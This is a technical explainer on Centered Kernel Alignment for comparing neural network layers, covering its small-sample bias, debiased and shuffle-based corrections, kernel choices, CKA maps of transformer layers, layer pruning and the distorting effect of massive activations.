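After the rotation, every state is at right angles to its old position, but the score is still 1 because rotating all the states together doesn't change the dot product between any two of them. A rotation like this made the logit lens fail in an earlier example, and CKA cannot detect it. Reflecting the states or reordering their coordinates doesn't change the score either. Multiplying all the states by 10 multiplies every entry of the Gram matrix by 100, which the normalisation cancels. Centring removes the added (5, 5), and without it the score for the shifted states would be 0.01.

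For the stretched states, $Y^\top X$ has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 36 + 4 = 40. The two norms in the denominator are 2.83 and 18.11, so the score is 40 / (2.83 × 18.11) = 0.78. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold instead of threefold gives 0.714, and with further stretching the score approaches 0.707, which is the score when the second coordinate is deleted. One coordinate with a very large variance can determine almost the whole score, which causes problems in CKA maps of language models.

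### Why stretching should lower the score

Stretching one coordinate by a factor of three loses no information, because the next layer could divide it by three. The next layer could likewise undo any other invertible linear map. This is the usual argument for a measure that is unaffected by all such maps, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the combinations of coordinates in two layers that correlate best with each other, regardless of their scale.

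Kornblith and colleagues rejected the requirement that a similarity measure ignore invertible linear maps because of a theorem. Suppose each hidden state has at least as many entries as there are inputs, and no input's state is a linear combination of the others. Then $X$ can be turned into any other such matrix $Y$ of the same shape by multiplying it by an invertible matrix $A$, so that $XA = Y$. A measure that ignores invertible maps therefore gives $X$ and $Y$ the same score against any third layer.

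The problem appears with just two inputs in two dimensions. Suppose one layer places them at (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles, and another places them at (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), almost in the same direction. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) converts the first arrangement into the second, so the measure has to treat the layers as equivalent. With 1,000 prompts and states of 4,096 numbers, it would treat practically every pair of layers as equivalent. Centring makes the states linearly dependent, but it removes only one dimension, so the argument still holds.

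They also argued that the size of a direction carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different starting weights developed similar large principal components, the directions of greatest variance. CKA gives these directions more weight. If $\lambda_X^i$ is the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th principal component (up to a constant factor) and $u_X^i$ lists the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1, then

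$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

CCA uses the same squared products without the weights. In the worked example, it gives 1 for the stretched layer, where CKA gives 0.78.

The theorem is a strong reason not to use CCA with few inputs, but it no longer applies when there are many more inputs than dimensions. Only the argument about variance then remains. Because CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions, two layers may contain the same information, in forms that later layers can use equally well, and still score far below 1. A drop in CKA between two layers is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost or computed anything, since the model may only have changed the relative size of some directions.

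### Can CKA find the matching layer?

To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional image classifiers with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. With a good measure, that should be the layer at the same depth.

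| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| HSIC without normalisation | 22.2% |
| Five versions of CCA | 1.4% to 15.1% |

The test left out the output layer, so random guessing among the remaining nine layers would be right about 11% of the time. Most versions of CCA did no better than chance. The gap between CKA and plain HSIC comes entirely from the normalisation, since a layer with large activations has a high HSIC with every other layer.

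The advantage over CCA largely disappeared on transformers. In a second test, the researchers trained ten models to translate English into German and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders, which process the input sentence. They gave each of 75,804 tokens its own row, so there were far more inputs than dimensions. With states taken from the residual stream, linear CKA identified the matching sublayer 73.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for one version of CCA and 98.1% for a nonlinear form of CKA. Linear CKA rose to 95.6% with states taken after the normalisation and its learned weights. Most CKA studies of language models use linear CKA on the residual stream, the setting where it did worst in this test.

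Both tests match layers between networks, whereas a study of where predictions form compares layers within one. Kornblith and colleagues also compared layers within image networks, after repeating the layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but the eightfold version fell to 91.3%. In that version, more than half of the layers had high CKA with the last one. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each layer's states, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers apparently did little. CKA showed where the states stopped changing much, but the classifier was needed to show that the answer was already available there.

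### How unrelated layers can score 0.80

All this assumes that the score describes the layers and not the particular sample of inputs. With few inputs, even unrelated representations get high scores. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each contain $n$ rows of $p$ independent random numbers, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The two matrices are unrelated, so the score should be 0.

Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is a sum of $n$ products of unrelated numbers. Its average is 0, but its average square is $n$. There are $p^2$ entries, so

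$$\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 \approx p^2 n$$

In $X^\top X$, the $p$ diagonal entries are sums of $n$ squares. Each is about $n$, so its square is about $n^2$. The other entries, about $p^2$ of them, again have an average square of $n$. Together they give

$$\|X^\top X\|_F^2 \approx pn^2 + p^2 n = pn(n+p)$$

The same holds for $Y$, so the denominator of CKA is also about $pn(n+p)$, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p^2 n}{pn(n+p)} = \frac{p}{n+p}$$

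For hidden states of 4,096 numbers and 1,000 inputs, unrelated layers score about 0.80. With 100,000 inputs, they score 0.04.

This happens because two random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, the dot product between two different inputs is typically around 64, compared with around 4,096 for an input with itself. The Gram matrix for 1,000 inputs has a million entries, but the 1,000 on the diagonal contribute about 80% of the sum of squares. The large diagonals therefore make the two Gram matrices look similar, and the score mostly reflects each input's similarity to itself.

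The bias also hides real differences. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that when two representations share part of their signal, the score still approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed. For Gaussian data, the calculation above extends to a true CKA of $c$ and gives roughly

$$\frac{cn + p}{n + p}$$

With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, layers with a true CKA of 0.25 would score 0.85, against 0.80 for unrelated layers.

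Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the bias. In the formula for unrelated data, the width $p$ is then replaced by an effective dimension, $(\sum_i \lambda^i)^2 / \sum_i (\lambda^i)^2$. It equals $p$ when all directions have the same variance and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. For the stretched states in the worked example, it is 1.2 instead of 2. All layers of a transformer have the same width, but their effective dimensions can differ, which makes the bias differ too. A pattern across depth in the ordinary score may therefore come partly from these differences in bias.

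### Debiased CKA

Since the trouble comes from the diagonal, the usual remedy is to set the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero. The result needs two correction terms for the centring. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the matrices without their diagonals, the estimator is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i l_i + \frac{s_K s_L}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

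Here $k_i$ and $l_i$ are the sums of row $i$ in $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the sums of all entries in each matrix.

Debiased CKA replaces all three HSIC terms in ordinary CKA with this estimator. Its values run from −1 to 1, so estimates for unrelated layers can fall on either side of zero. A small negative score means that the sample shows no similarity.

Randomly shuffling the states among the four inputs of the worked example destroys any real correspondence. In one shuffle out of three, inputs 1 and 2 are still opposites, and ordinary CKA is 1. In the others it is 0.5, as in the last row of the earlier table, and all of that 0.5 comes from the diagonal. Ordinary CKA therefore averages 0.67. Debiased CKA is 1 in the first case and −0.5 in the others, so it averages exactly 0. However, four inputs are still too few. Debiased CKA also gives 1 for the stretched states,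 because such a small table contains hardly any information without its diagonal.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) tested debiased CKA by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. An approximation the paper quotes for ordinary CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. In the experiment, ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

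They then compared layers of two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. In one analysis they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the brain response to a different one. Ordinary CKA barely fell, and in some brain regions it did not fall at all, while debiased CKA dropped to zero. With the correct order, debiased CKA recovered a pattern from earlier research, in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later ones. Its scores were small, and for one of the two recording methods they were zero even in the correct order, which may reflect noisy data. The random matrices are a cleaner test because their true similarity is known.

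For language models, the evidence comes from work on fingerprinting, which tests whether one model derives from another. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, note that an existing method uses CKA with only 200 prompts. On unrelated Gaussian data with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, they got a CKA score of 0.976, as $p/(n+p)$ predicts. Debiasing reduced it to 0.001.

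The effect on real models was much smaller. Tang and colleagues took the last token's state at layer 18 in 14 models from seven families, again for 200 prompts. Between unrelated models, ordinary CKA averaged 0.718 and debiased CKA 0.646, so most of the similarity was not an artefact of the small sample. The formula above gives roughly the same gap for Gaussian states with about 50 dimensions, which suggests that a few directions hold most of the variance in these models' states.

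Training did not account for all of the similarity either. In a related comparison across layers, seven unrelated models had an average debiased CKA of 0.69. With all the weights replaced by random ones, the average was still 0.46, presumably because even an untrained network produces similar states for prompts that share tokens. Zero is the right baseline for unrelated data, but not for two networks that read the same text.

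In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to a language model's averaged states increased ordinary CKA, as did shuffling. The noise result is expected from the analysis above, because noise that is equally strong in all directions increases the effective dimension. Since ordinary CKA can rise in this way, the paper uses debiased CKA as its main measure.

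### Shuffling as an alternative correction

Gröger and colleagues estimate the bias by experiment instead. They shuffle the rows of one matrix a few hundred times, compute ordinary CKA each time and take the value $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA} - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

or 0 if that is negative. In the Gaussian example, a score of 0.853 with a threshold of about 0.804 becomes 0.25, the true value. On CKA, the method closely matches the debiased formula, and it also works for similarity measures that have no such formula.

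The correction weakened a prominent earlier finding that language models' states become more similar to those of image models as the language models improve. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 pairs of images and captions and 204 pairs of models. After correction, the correlation between linear CKA and language model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they no longer saw a systematic increase in CKA with model size.

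Part of that inflation came from choosing the best of many layer pairs. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above the average. In simulations with unrelated data, the highest score rose with the number of layers. Correcting each pair separately did not remove the effect. Removing it required repeatedly shuffling the inputs, recomputing the whole grid of scores and taking its maximum. A claim that some layer "best matches" another needs the same correction.

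Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but neighbouring tokens in a passage share a topic and much of their context. A study that gives every token its own row may have 100,000 rows from only 200 passages, so its shuffling should preserve the grouping by passage. The debiased formula also assumes independent inputs, so the large number of rows can make the study's CKA estimates seem more reliable than they are.

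### Why "debiased" does not mean "unbiased"

Some papers call the corrected score unbiased CKA. Its HSIC estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, but CKA divides one HSIC by the square root of the product of two others, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in every case if the data contain a sample of neurons as well as a sample of inputs. They construct a family of examples in which the average value of any estimator must be a polynomial in a certain parameter but the true CKA is not, so the two can't be equal for every value of that parameter.

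Sampling neurons can also reverse the direction of the bias. When an experiment records a few hundred neurons out of millions, the goal is to estimate the similarity between the full populations. Xiong and colleagues describe two populations with a true CKA of 1 for which the ordinary estimate approaches $p/(n+p)$, where $p$ is now the number of recorded neurons. The expression is the same as before, but here the estimate is too low instead of too high. Debiased CKA does not fix this. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that debiased CKA can come arbitrarily close to zero for perfectly aligned populations, and offers an estimator that corrects for sampling of both inputs and neurons.

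This is mainly a problem for neuroscience. Language model researchers can record every entry of the hidden state, so only the inputs are a sample. They would face the problem if they kept a random subset of the entries to save memory.

Xiong and colleagues analyse a distance that has an unbiased estimator, $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K) + \mathrm{HSIC}(L,L) - 2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$, with Gram matrices divided by the number of neurons. It avoids the division that makes CKA hard to estimate without bias, but it depends on the size of the states. States in a transformer tend to grow with depth, so two layers with identical arrangements could be far apart.

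### Kernels and implementations

The dot product is only one way to fill a Gram matrix. The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which gives 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls, and researchers usually choose it as a fraction of the median distance between inputs. With a small bandwidth, only close neighbours count. The four-input example gives different scores with each choice:

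| Second layer | Linear | RBF, σ = median distance | RBF, σ = 0.4 × median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate stretched threefold | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| States of inputs 2 and 3 swapped | 0.50 | 0.72 | above 0.99 |

With the smallest bandwidth, the four points are so far apart relative to $\sigma$ that each is similar only to itself. Both Gram matrices are then nearly diagonal, and almost any two layers look identical. This is the same bias as in the previous sections, but here the kernel causes it instead of the width.

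Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, with the translation models as the exception. For states from the residual stream of those models, CKA correctly matched 73.6% of sublayers with a linear kernel. With an RBF kernel, it matched 76.2% at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, 98.1% at 0.4 and 90.0% at 0.8.

The name "CKA" also covers versions that differ in the kernel, the estimator of HSIC and the form of the final score. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) examined the code accompanying five papers and needed 12 names to cover the versions of CKA in it. One estimator, for example, uses only the entries below the diagonal after centring, which reduces the bias without removing it. Some code returns the arccosine of CKA, which is a distance,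 so the stretched layer would score 0.67 instead of 0.78 and a perfect match would score 0.

These versions gave widely different scores on the same two datasets. There is no simple way to convert one version's scores to another's, because two versions can rank the same pairs of datasets differently. Cloos and colleagues used artificial datasets with 40 inputs and 20 dimensions. The choice of HSIC estimator matters a great deal at that size, since unrelated Gaussian data of the same shape would score 0.33 without debiasing. With many more inputs than effective dimensions, the estimators would agree closely, but the differences between kernels and between forms of the score would remain.

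## What do CKA maps of transformer layers show, and what can distort them?

A CKA map is a grid with one row and one column per layer, and each cell holds the CKA score of two layers. The map of a 32-layer model has 1,024 cells, but only 496 need computing, because the score is the same in both directions and every layer scores 1 against itself. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) reports that computing the scores takes about 11.5 seconds for Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, with 512 samples of text.

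### From inputs to a map

Studies differ in what they count as one input. Usama and Jung averaged the states of all 128 tokens in each sample. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 language models, uses the state at the last token of each prompt. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) gives every token its own row in the activation matrix. It also takes activations from 11 places inside each layer, so a 32-layer model would produce a 352-row map. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) also uses one row per token, but computes a separate score for each query and averages the scores over 100 queries.

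Using only the last token's activations suits questions about the next word, because the model predicts that word at the last position. Averaging over tokens mixes in earlier positions, where the model predicts other words. If each token has its own row, much of the variation comes from differences between kinds of token, such as commas and nouns, so the map may show little about how prompts differ.

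When a run of layers arranges the inputs in nearly the same way, their high scores form a square block on the diagonal. If only neighbouring layers resemble each other, the high scores form a narrow band, which shows that the arrangement keeps changing with depth. A sharp edge means a single layer changed the arrangement a lot.

Only the cells far from the diagonal distinguish a block from a band, because adjacent layers can score high in both. CKA is a cosine, so a score of 0.99 between adjacent layers corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. Ten such steps in the same direction add up to 81 degrees, which is a CKA of 0.16. If each step instead goes in a new direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, the score after ten steps is still 0.90.

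### Blocks in language models

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, computed CKA maps for LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The middle layers form a large block of high similarity, while the first two layers and the last one have lower scores with the rest. The researchers concluded that the middle layers are highly redundant and merged some of them, leaving the first two and the last untouched.

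Usama and Jung mapped thirteen models from six families, with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. They call two layers similar if their CKA is at least 0.8, and they found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many similar pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones. That ratio is less striking than it looks, because a 36-layer model has only 35 adjacent pairs but 595 non-adjacent ones. If every pair were similar, the ratio would be 17. Dividing their counts by the number of possible pairs gives a fairer comparison:

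| Model | Layers | Adjacent pairs that are similar | Non-adjacent pairs that are similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 100% | 93% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 100% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 97% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 96% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 91% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 98% | 19% |

In every model, adjacent layers are at least as likely to pass the similarity threshold as distant ones, but how far the similarity extends varies widely. In Gemma-2-2B, even the first and last layers pass, so no layer stands apart by this criterion, while in Qwen2.5-14B four out of five distant pairs fail. The threshold is lenient for 512 inputs, because small-sample bias alone would give unrelated Gaussian data of Qwen2.5-7B's width a score of 0.88. Real hidden states have fewer effective dimensions, though, so their bias should be smaller.

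In Qwen2.5-7B, layers 0 to 2 fall into the same group as layers near the end of the network, despite the middle layers between them. Usama and Jung attribute this to the late states returning towards the embedding space. A large component present only in the middle layers, which several language models have, could produce the same pattern.

Layers at similar relative depths also resemble each other across models. Wolfram and Schein (2025) showed this for 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, using nearest neighbours instead of CKA. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and found, for every text and layer, the ten other texts with the most similar last-token states. Then they measured how many of these neighbours two layers shared.

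For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the text's ten nearest neighbours. Two random sets of ten would share even one neighbour for only about one text in twenty. Many of the neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the overlap may come from that ending. At layer 30 of Llama, all ten neighbours were different from those at layer 10, and six of them were also neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma.

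For every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar on average than other pairs of layers. The match was only roughly proportional. Between Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model matched only a few in the smaller one. The match also depended on the input text. The original Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version were similar at all depths on web text, but their late layers differed on prompts that contained instructions.

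Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B. Most pairs of distant layers in this model have a CKA above 0.8, yet a text's nearest neighbours can change completely between layers 10 and 30. The studies used different texts and token positions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that which inputs lie closest together can change considerably within a block of layers with high CKA.

### Similarity from the residual stream alone

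Some of the similarity follows from the residual stream, where the old arrangement persists unless a layer cancels it. Suppose the states entering a layer vary equally along $p$ directions, and the layer adds an unrelated signal along $p$ other directions. Let $r$ be the typical length of this signal divided by the typical length of the incoming states, both measured from their averages. With many inputs, the CKA between the states before and after the layer is

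$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^4}}$$

Because of the fourth power, CKA changes little when the added signal is of moderate size. Adding a signal half as long as the state lowers the score only to 0.97, and adding one a fifth as long lowers it to 0.999. *AttnDiff* (2026), which describes a way to detect whether one model derives from another, gives the more general bound $1 - \mathrm{CKA} \le 2\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change in the centred Gram matrix relative to the matrix itself. In this example, $\varepsilon = r^2$.

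CKA also falls slowly when many layers each make a small addition. If twenty layers each add a signal a fifth as long as the original state, all along separate directions, these additions make up 44% of the final variance. The CKA between the first state and the last is still 0.98, so the map would show the twenty layers as a solid block.

Usama and Jung attribute their blocks mainly to this mechanism. In models that normalise the input to each layer but not the residual stream, the states grow with depth, so each new contribution is proportionally smaller. But addition cannot be the only cause of blocks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, note that image networks develop them with and without residual connections.

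A small change in the state can also settle the prediction. The four-input example from the previous section had the states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose each state also has a third coordinate of 0, which the next layer raises to 0.2 for inputs 1 and 2 and lowers to −0.2 for inputs 3 and 4. Suppose too that the unembedding matrix has the row (0, 0, 10) for "Paris" and (0, 0, −10) for "Lyon", with no other tokens and no normalisation. Before the layer, the lens gives both words 50% for every input. After it, "Paris" has 98% for inputs 1 and 2, and "Lyon" has 98% for inputs 3 and 4. The CKA between the two layers is still 0.998.

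The prediction forms entirely in this layer, but a CKA map would not show it. The unembedding matrix multiplies the third coordinate by ten, while CKA weights each direction only by how much the states vary along it. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment with the same outcome in trained networks. Removing low-variance directions hardly affected CKA, even when probes became much less accurate.

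### Are similar layers redundant?

A high CKA score between two successive layers means only that the second added little compared with what was already in the residual stream. The model may still need that addition. A block of high scores in a CKA map can therefore suggest which layers to try deleting to make a model smaller and faster, but it doesn't show that the model can do without them.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared ways to choose which of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers to remove. One method, the interchange test, swaps the weights of two layers and measures the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. A small divergence means the order of the two layers hardly matters. The replacement test instead copies one layer's weights over another's. Garcia then deleted the chosen layers and, without retraining the model, measured perplexity on 5,000 words of Wikipedia text.

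| Method of choice | One layer removed | Rise in perplexity | Three layers removed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 17 | 2.5% | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% |
| Random | 10 | 6.6% | 10, 20, 25 | 17.2% |
| CKA | 7 | 9.6% | 7, 9, 17 | 24.3% |
| Replacement | 32 | 11.2% | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% |

The layers chosen by CKA were worse than the random ones in both cases, though each random result comes from a single choice. Deleting layer 6, which is next to CKA's choice, raised perplexity by 73.9%, so neighbouring layers can differ greatly in importance.

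The interchange test isn't dependable everywhere either. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing three layers chosen by the interchange test raised perplexity by 40.3%, about the same as removing three random layers (40.4%). On Qwen3-8B, the replacement test did worse than CKA, even though it comes closest to measuring whether one layer can do another's job. Tests that measure the effect on the output therefore don't guarantee a good choice of layers to remove, and the safest evidence that a layer is redundant is the result of removing it.

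Usama and Jung's compression experiments also show that similar layers aren't interchangeable. They grouped each model's layers by how similar their states were, kept one layer per group, which left half of the layers, and briefly retrained the result. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, keeping the layer most similar to the others in its group gave a perplexity of 450. Keeping the layer that changed its input most gave 35, which is better but still far above the original model's 6.4. The choice of layer would hardly matter if all the layers in a group had the same function.

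The map still contains useful information. On Qwen2.5-7B, grouping layers by CKA led to a perplexity of 49, compared with 100 for equal-sized groups of consecutive layers, although grouping by cosine similarity did better, at 35. Ding and colleagues likewise shortened LLaMA2-7B by 20% with a moderate loss in average accuracy on seven tests, from 66.8% to 61.9% after retraining. However, they checked each merger by comparing the final hidden states before and after it, rather than relying on the CKA map, and stopped when the states differed too much.

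Another way to test a measure's practical value is to damage one layer at a time and see whether the measure predicts the loss of accuracy. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) does this by resetting layers to their initial weights or giving them new random ones. CKA distinguished the two kinds of damage but predicted accuracy less well than two other measures, activation disagreement and Jensen–Shannon divergence.

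### How a few inputs can decide the score

Nguyen and colleagues point out that if one principal component holds nearly all the variance in both layers, the formula from the previous section reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \langle u_X^1, u_Y^1\rangle^2$$

This is the squared cosine between the inputs' positions along the two dominant components. The layers may differ in every other direction without affecting it.

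A single input can create such a component. If its centred state is $c$ times as long as the others, its diagonal entry in the Gram matrix is $c^2$ times as large as theirs. CKA squares the entries to compute the norm, so that entry's contribution grows as $c^4$. With 1,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 50, if one input's centred state is about twelve times as long as the rest, its diagonal entry contributes as much as the other 999 inputs together.

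This can distort the score in either direction. When the same input is extreme in both layers, CKA approaches 1 regardless of the others. When it is extreme in only one, CKA collapses. Davari and colleagues proved a formula for the second case. Take two identical copies of $n$ states and move one state $x$ in one copy further and further away. The score then approaches

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|x\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x_i\|^2}$$

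where $d$ is the effective dimension and all lengths are measured before the move. For a typical state among 1,000, with $d = 50$, the limit is 0.007. The two copies are identical at 999 of 1,000 points, and CKA reports almost no similarity.

The theorem also covers moving a whole group of inputs. If a flat boundary separates two classes, shifting one class parallel to the boundary lowers CKA, even though the same classifier still works with the same margin. This doesn't affect the next layer's output if that layer's weights are at right angles to the shift.

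Davari and colleagues adjusted trained networks so that their CKA scores became much higher or lower while their outputs hardly changed. A CKA map alone therefore can't show that two networks, or two layers, work alike or differently. Because these networks were altered deliberately, they don't show that ordinary training produces misleading maps.

Simply duplicating features can also distort CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero for two networks that compute the same function and differ only in how often they duplicate their features. Suppose two layers encode the same two unrelated features with equal variance. If one layer stores nine copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other layer stores one copy of the first and nine of the second, their CKA is 0.22.

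Noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations can reduce their CKA to about $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the original uses and $P$ is the number of inputs. With 50 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.22. CKA falls because the noise makes only one Gram matrix nearly diagonal. When noise makes both nearly diagonal, it raises ordinary CKA, as in the previous section.

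Ordinary training does produce dominant inputs, at least in image networks. Nguyen and colleagues studied a 164-layer network whose CKA map had a clear block. Most images had small values along the block's dominant component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. Those few had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another. When the researchers left out the 10% of images with the largest values, the block disappeared in all three runs. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

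The researchers used a debiased estimator, so debiasing does not protect against this problem. They also found a way to train networks without the block that did not harm accuracy on new images, which suggests that the block contributed little to the task.

Differences between groups of prompts can dominate a map in the same way. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, describe two clusters that lie very far apart. Shuffling the points within one cluster destroys its internal arrangement, but CKA stays close to 1 because the distance between the clusters dominates the score. If the prompts mix questions about capitals with computer code, the map could therefore not show that a layer rearranges the capitals. A map made from only one kind of prompt would be more sensitive to such changes.

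### Massive activations

In language models, a few very large entries in the hidden states are a likely source of dominant inputs. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found up to four in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, with sizes of about 2,600, 1,500, 800 and 480, compared with a median of 0.2. The large entries in this model occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In some other models they occur only at the first token, and in others also at words such as "and" and "of".

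The problem persists in newer models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes values in Gemma-3 that exceed 65,536 and overflow a common 16-bit number format. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single number in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether a token develops massive activations.

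These entries behave like constants. The model depends on them, but their small variations from text to text carry almost no information. When Sun and colleagues set the four in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model stopped working and its perplexity became infinite. When the entries were set to their average values instead, perplexity stayed at 5.47.

How strongly massive activations affect a CKA map depends on which states it includes. Suppose every token has its own row and each text has 128 tokens. The first token of each text then has two huge coordinates where most other tokens have values near zero, which creates a variance of about 70,000 along one direction. If the model's 4,096 coordinates otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.5, in line with the values Sun and colleagues report, their variances add up to about 1,000. Two layers that both contain the massive activations would therefore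 have a CKA score above 0.999 even if their states were otherwise unrelated.

Averaging over tokens weakens the effect of massive activations but doesn't remove it. Every text has a first token, so centring removes most of that token's contribution. Centring removes less of the contribution from a full stop or line break, because some texts lack one. Even the smallest of the four values adds 3.7 to an average over 128 tokens, so the few texts without such a token could become outliers. A map of last tokens is safest in models that have massive activations only at the first token. In Mistral-7B and Phi-2, such a map could still include massive activations if prompts end in a comma or "of".

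Massive activations tend to appear within a single layer and fade over the last few. In LLaMA2-7B, they begin at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Ding and colleagues' map of the same model has a block spanning nearly the same layers. The block's edges may mark where the massive activations begin and end, or the match could be a coincidence, since early and late layers may also do different work. Recomputing the map without the affected tokens would show which explanation is right.

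In the thirteen-model study, 5% of token positions in Mistral-7B accounted for 68% of the variance between positions, compared with 14% to 16% in other models. Usama and Jung attribute this to a form of attention in which each token can draw only on recent text, but massive activations at many delimiters and common words could also explain it.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to leave out the dominant inputs. For a language model, that can mean dropping the first token and delimiters. The map then no longer describes those positions, and when the extreme inputs are not so easy to identify, the result depends on how many the researcher removes. Another option is to replace each massive entry with its average. Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that this loses little that the model uses, but the researcher has to find the right coordinates and tokens for every model.

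Scaling every state to the same length prevents long states from dominating, but it discards their original lengths. When a state has a massive activation, scaling leaves that coordinate large and shrinks all the others to almost nothing, so the states of such tokens become nearly identical.

Neighbour-based measures, like the one Wolfram and Schein used, ignore distances beyond the nearest few inputs. They are therefore sensitive to local changes that CKA misses, but they can miss a rearrangement of whole clusters. In one of Soares and colleagues' examples, a cluster moves far away but every point keeps the same neighbours, so the score remains perfect.

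The score also depends on the number of inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that an input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it among 20,000 inputs than among 2,000. On the larger set, the measure therefore compares finer distinctions, and the overlap usually falls. The overlap is more stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

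Ordinal measures compare only the order of distances. Soares and colleagues propose the Triplet Similarity Index, which takes three inputs A, B and C and checks in each layer whether A is closer to B than to C. The score is the share of triplets on which the two layers agree. Unrelated representations score about 0.5 regardless of their width or the number of inputs, so the index doesn't have CKA's small-sample bias. About 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate the score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

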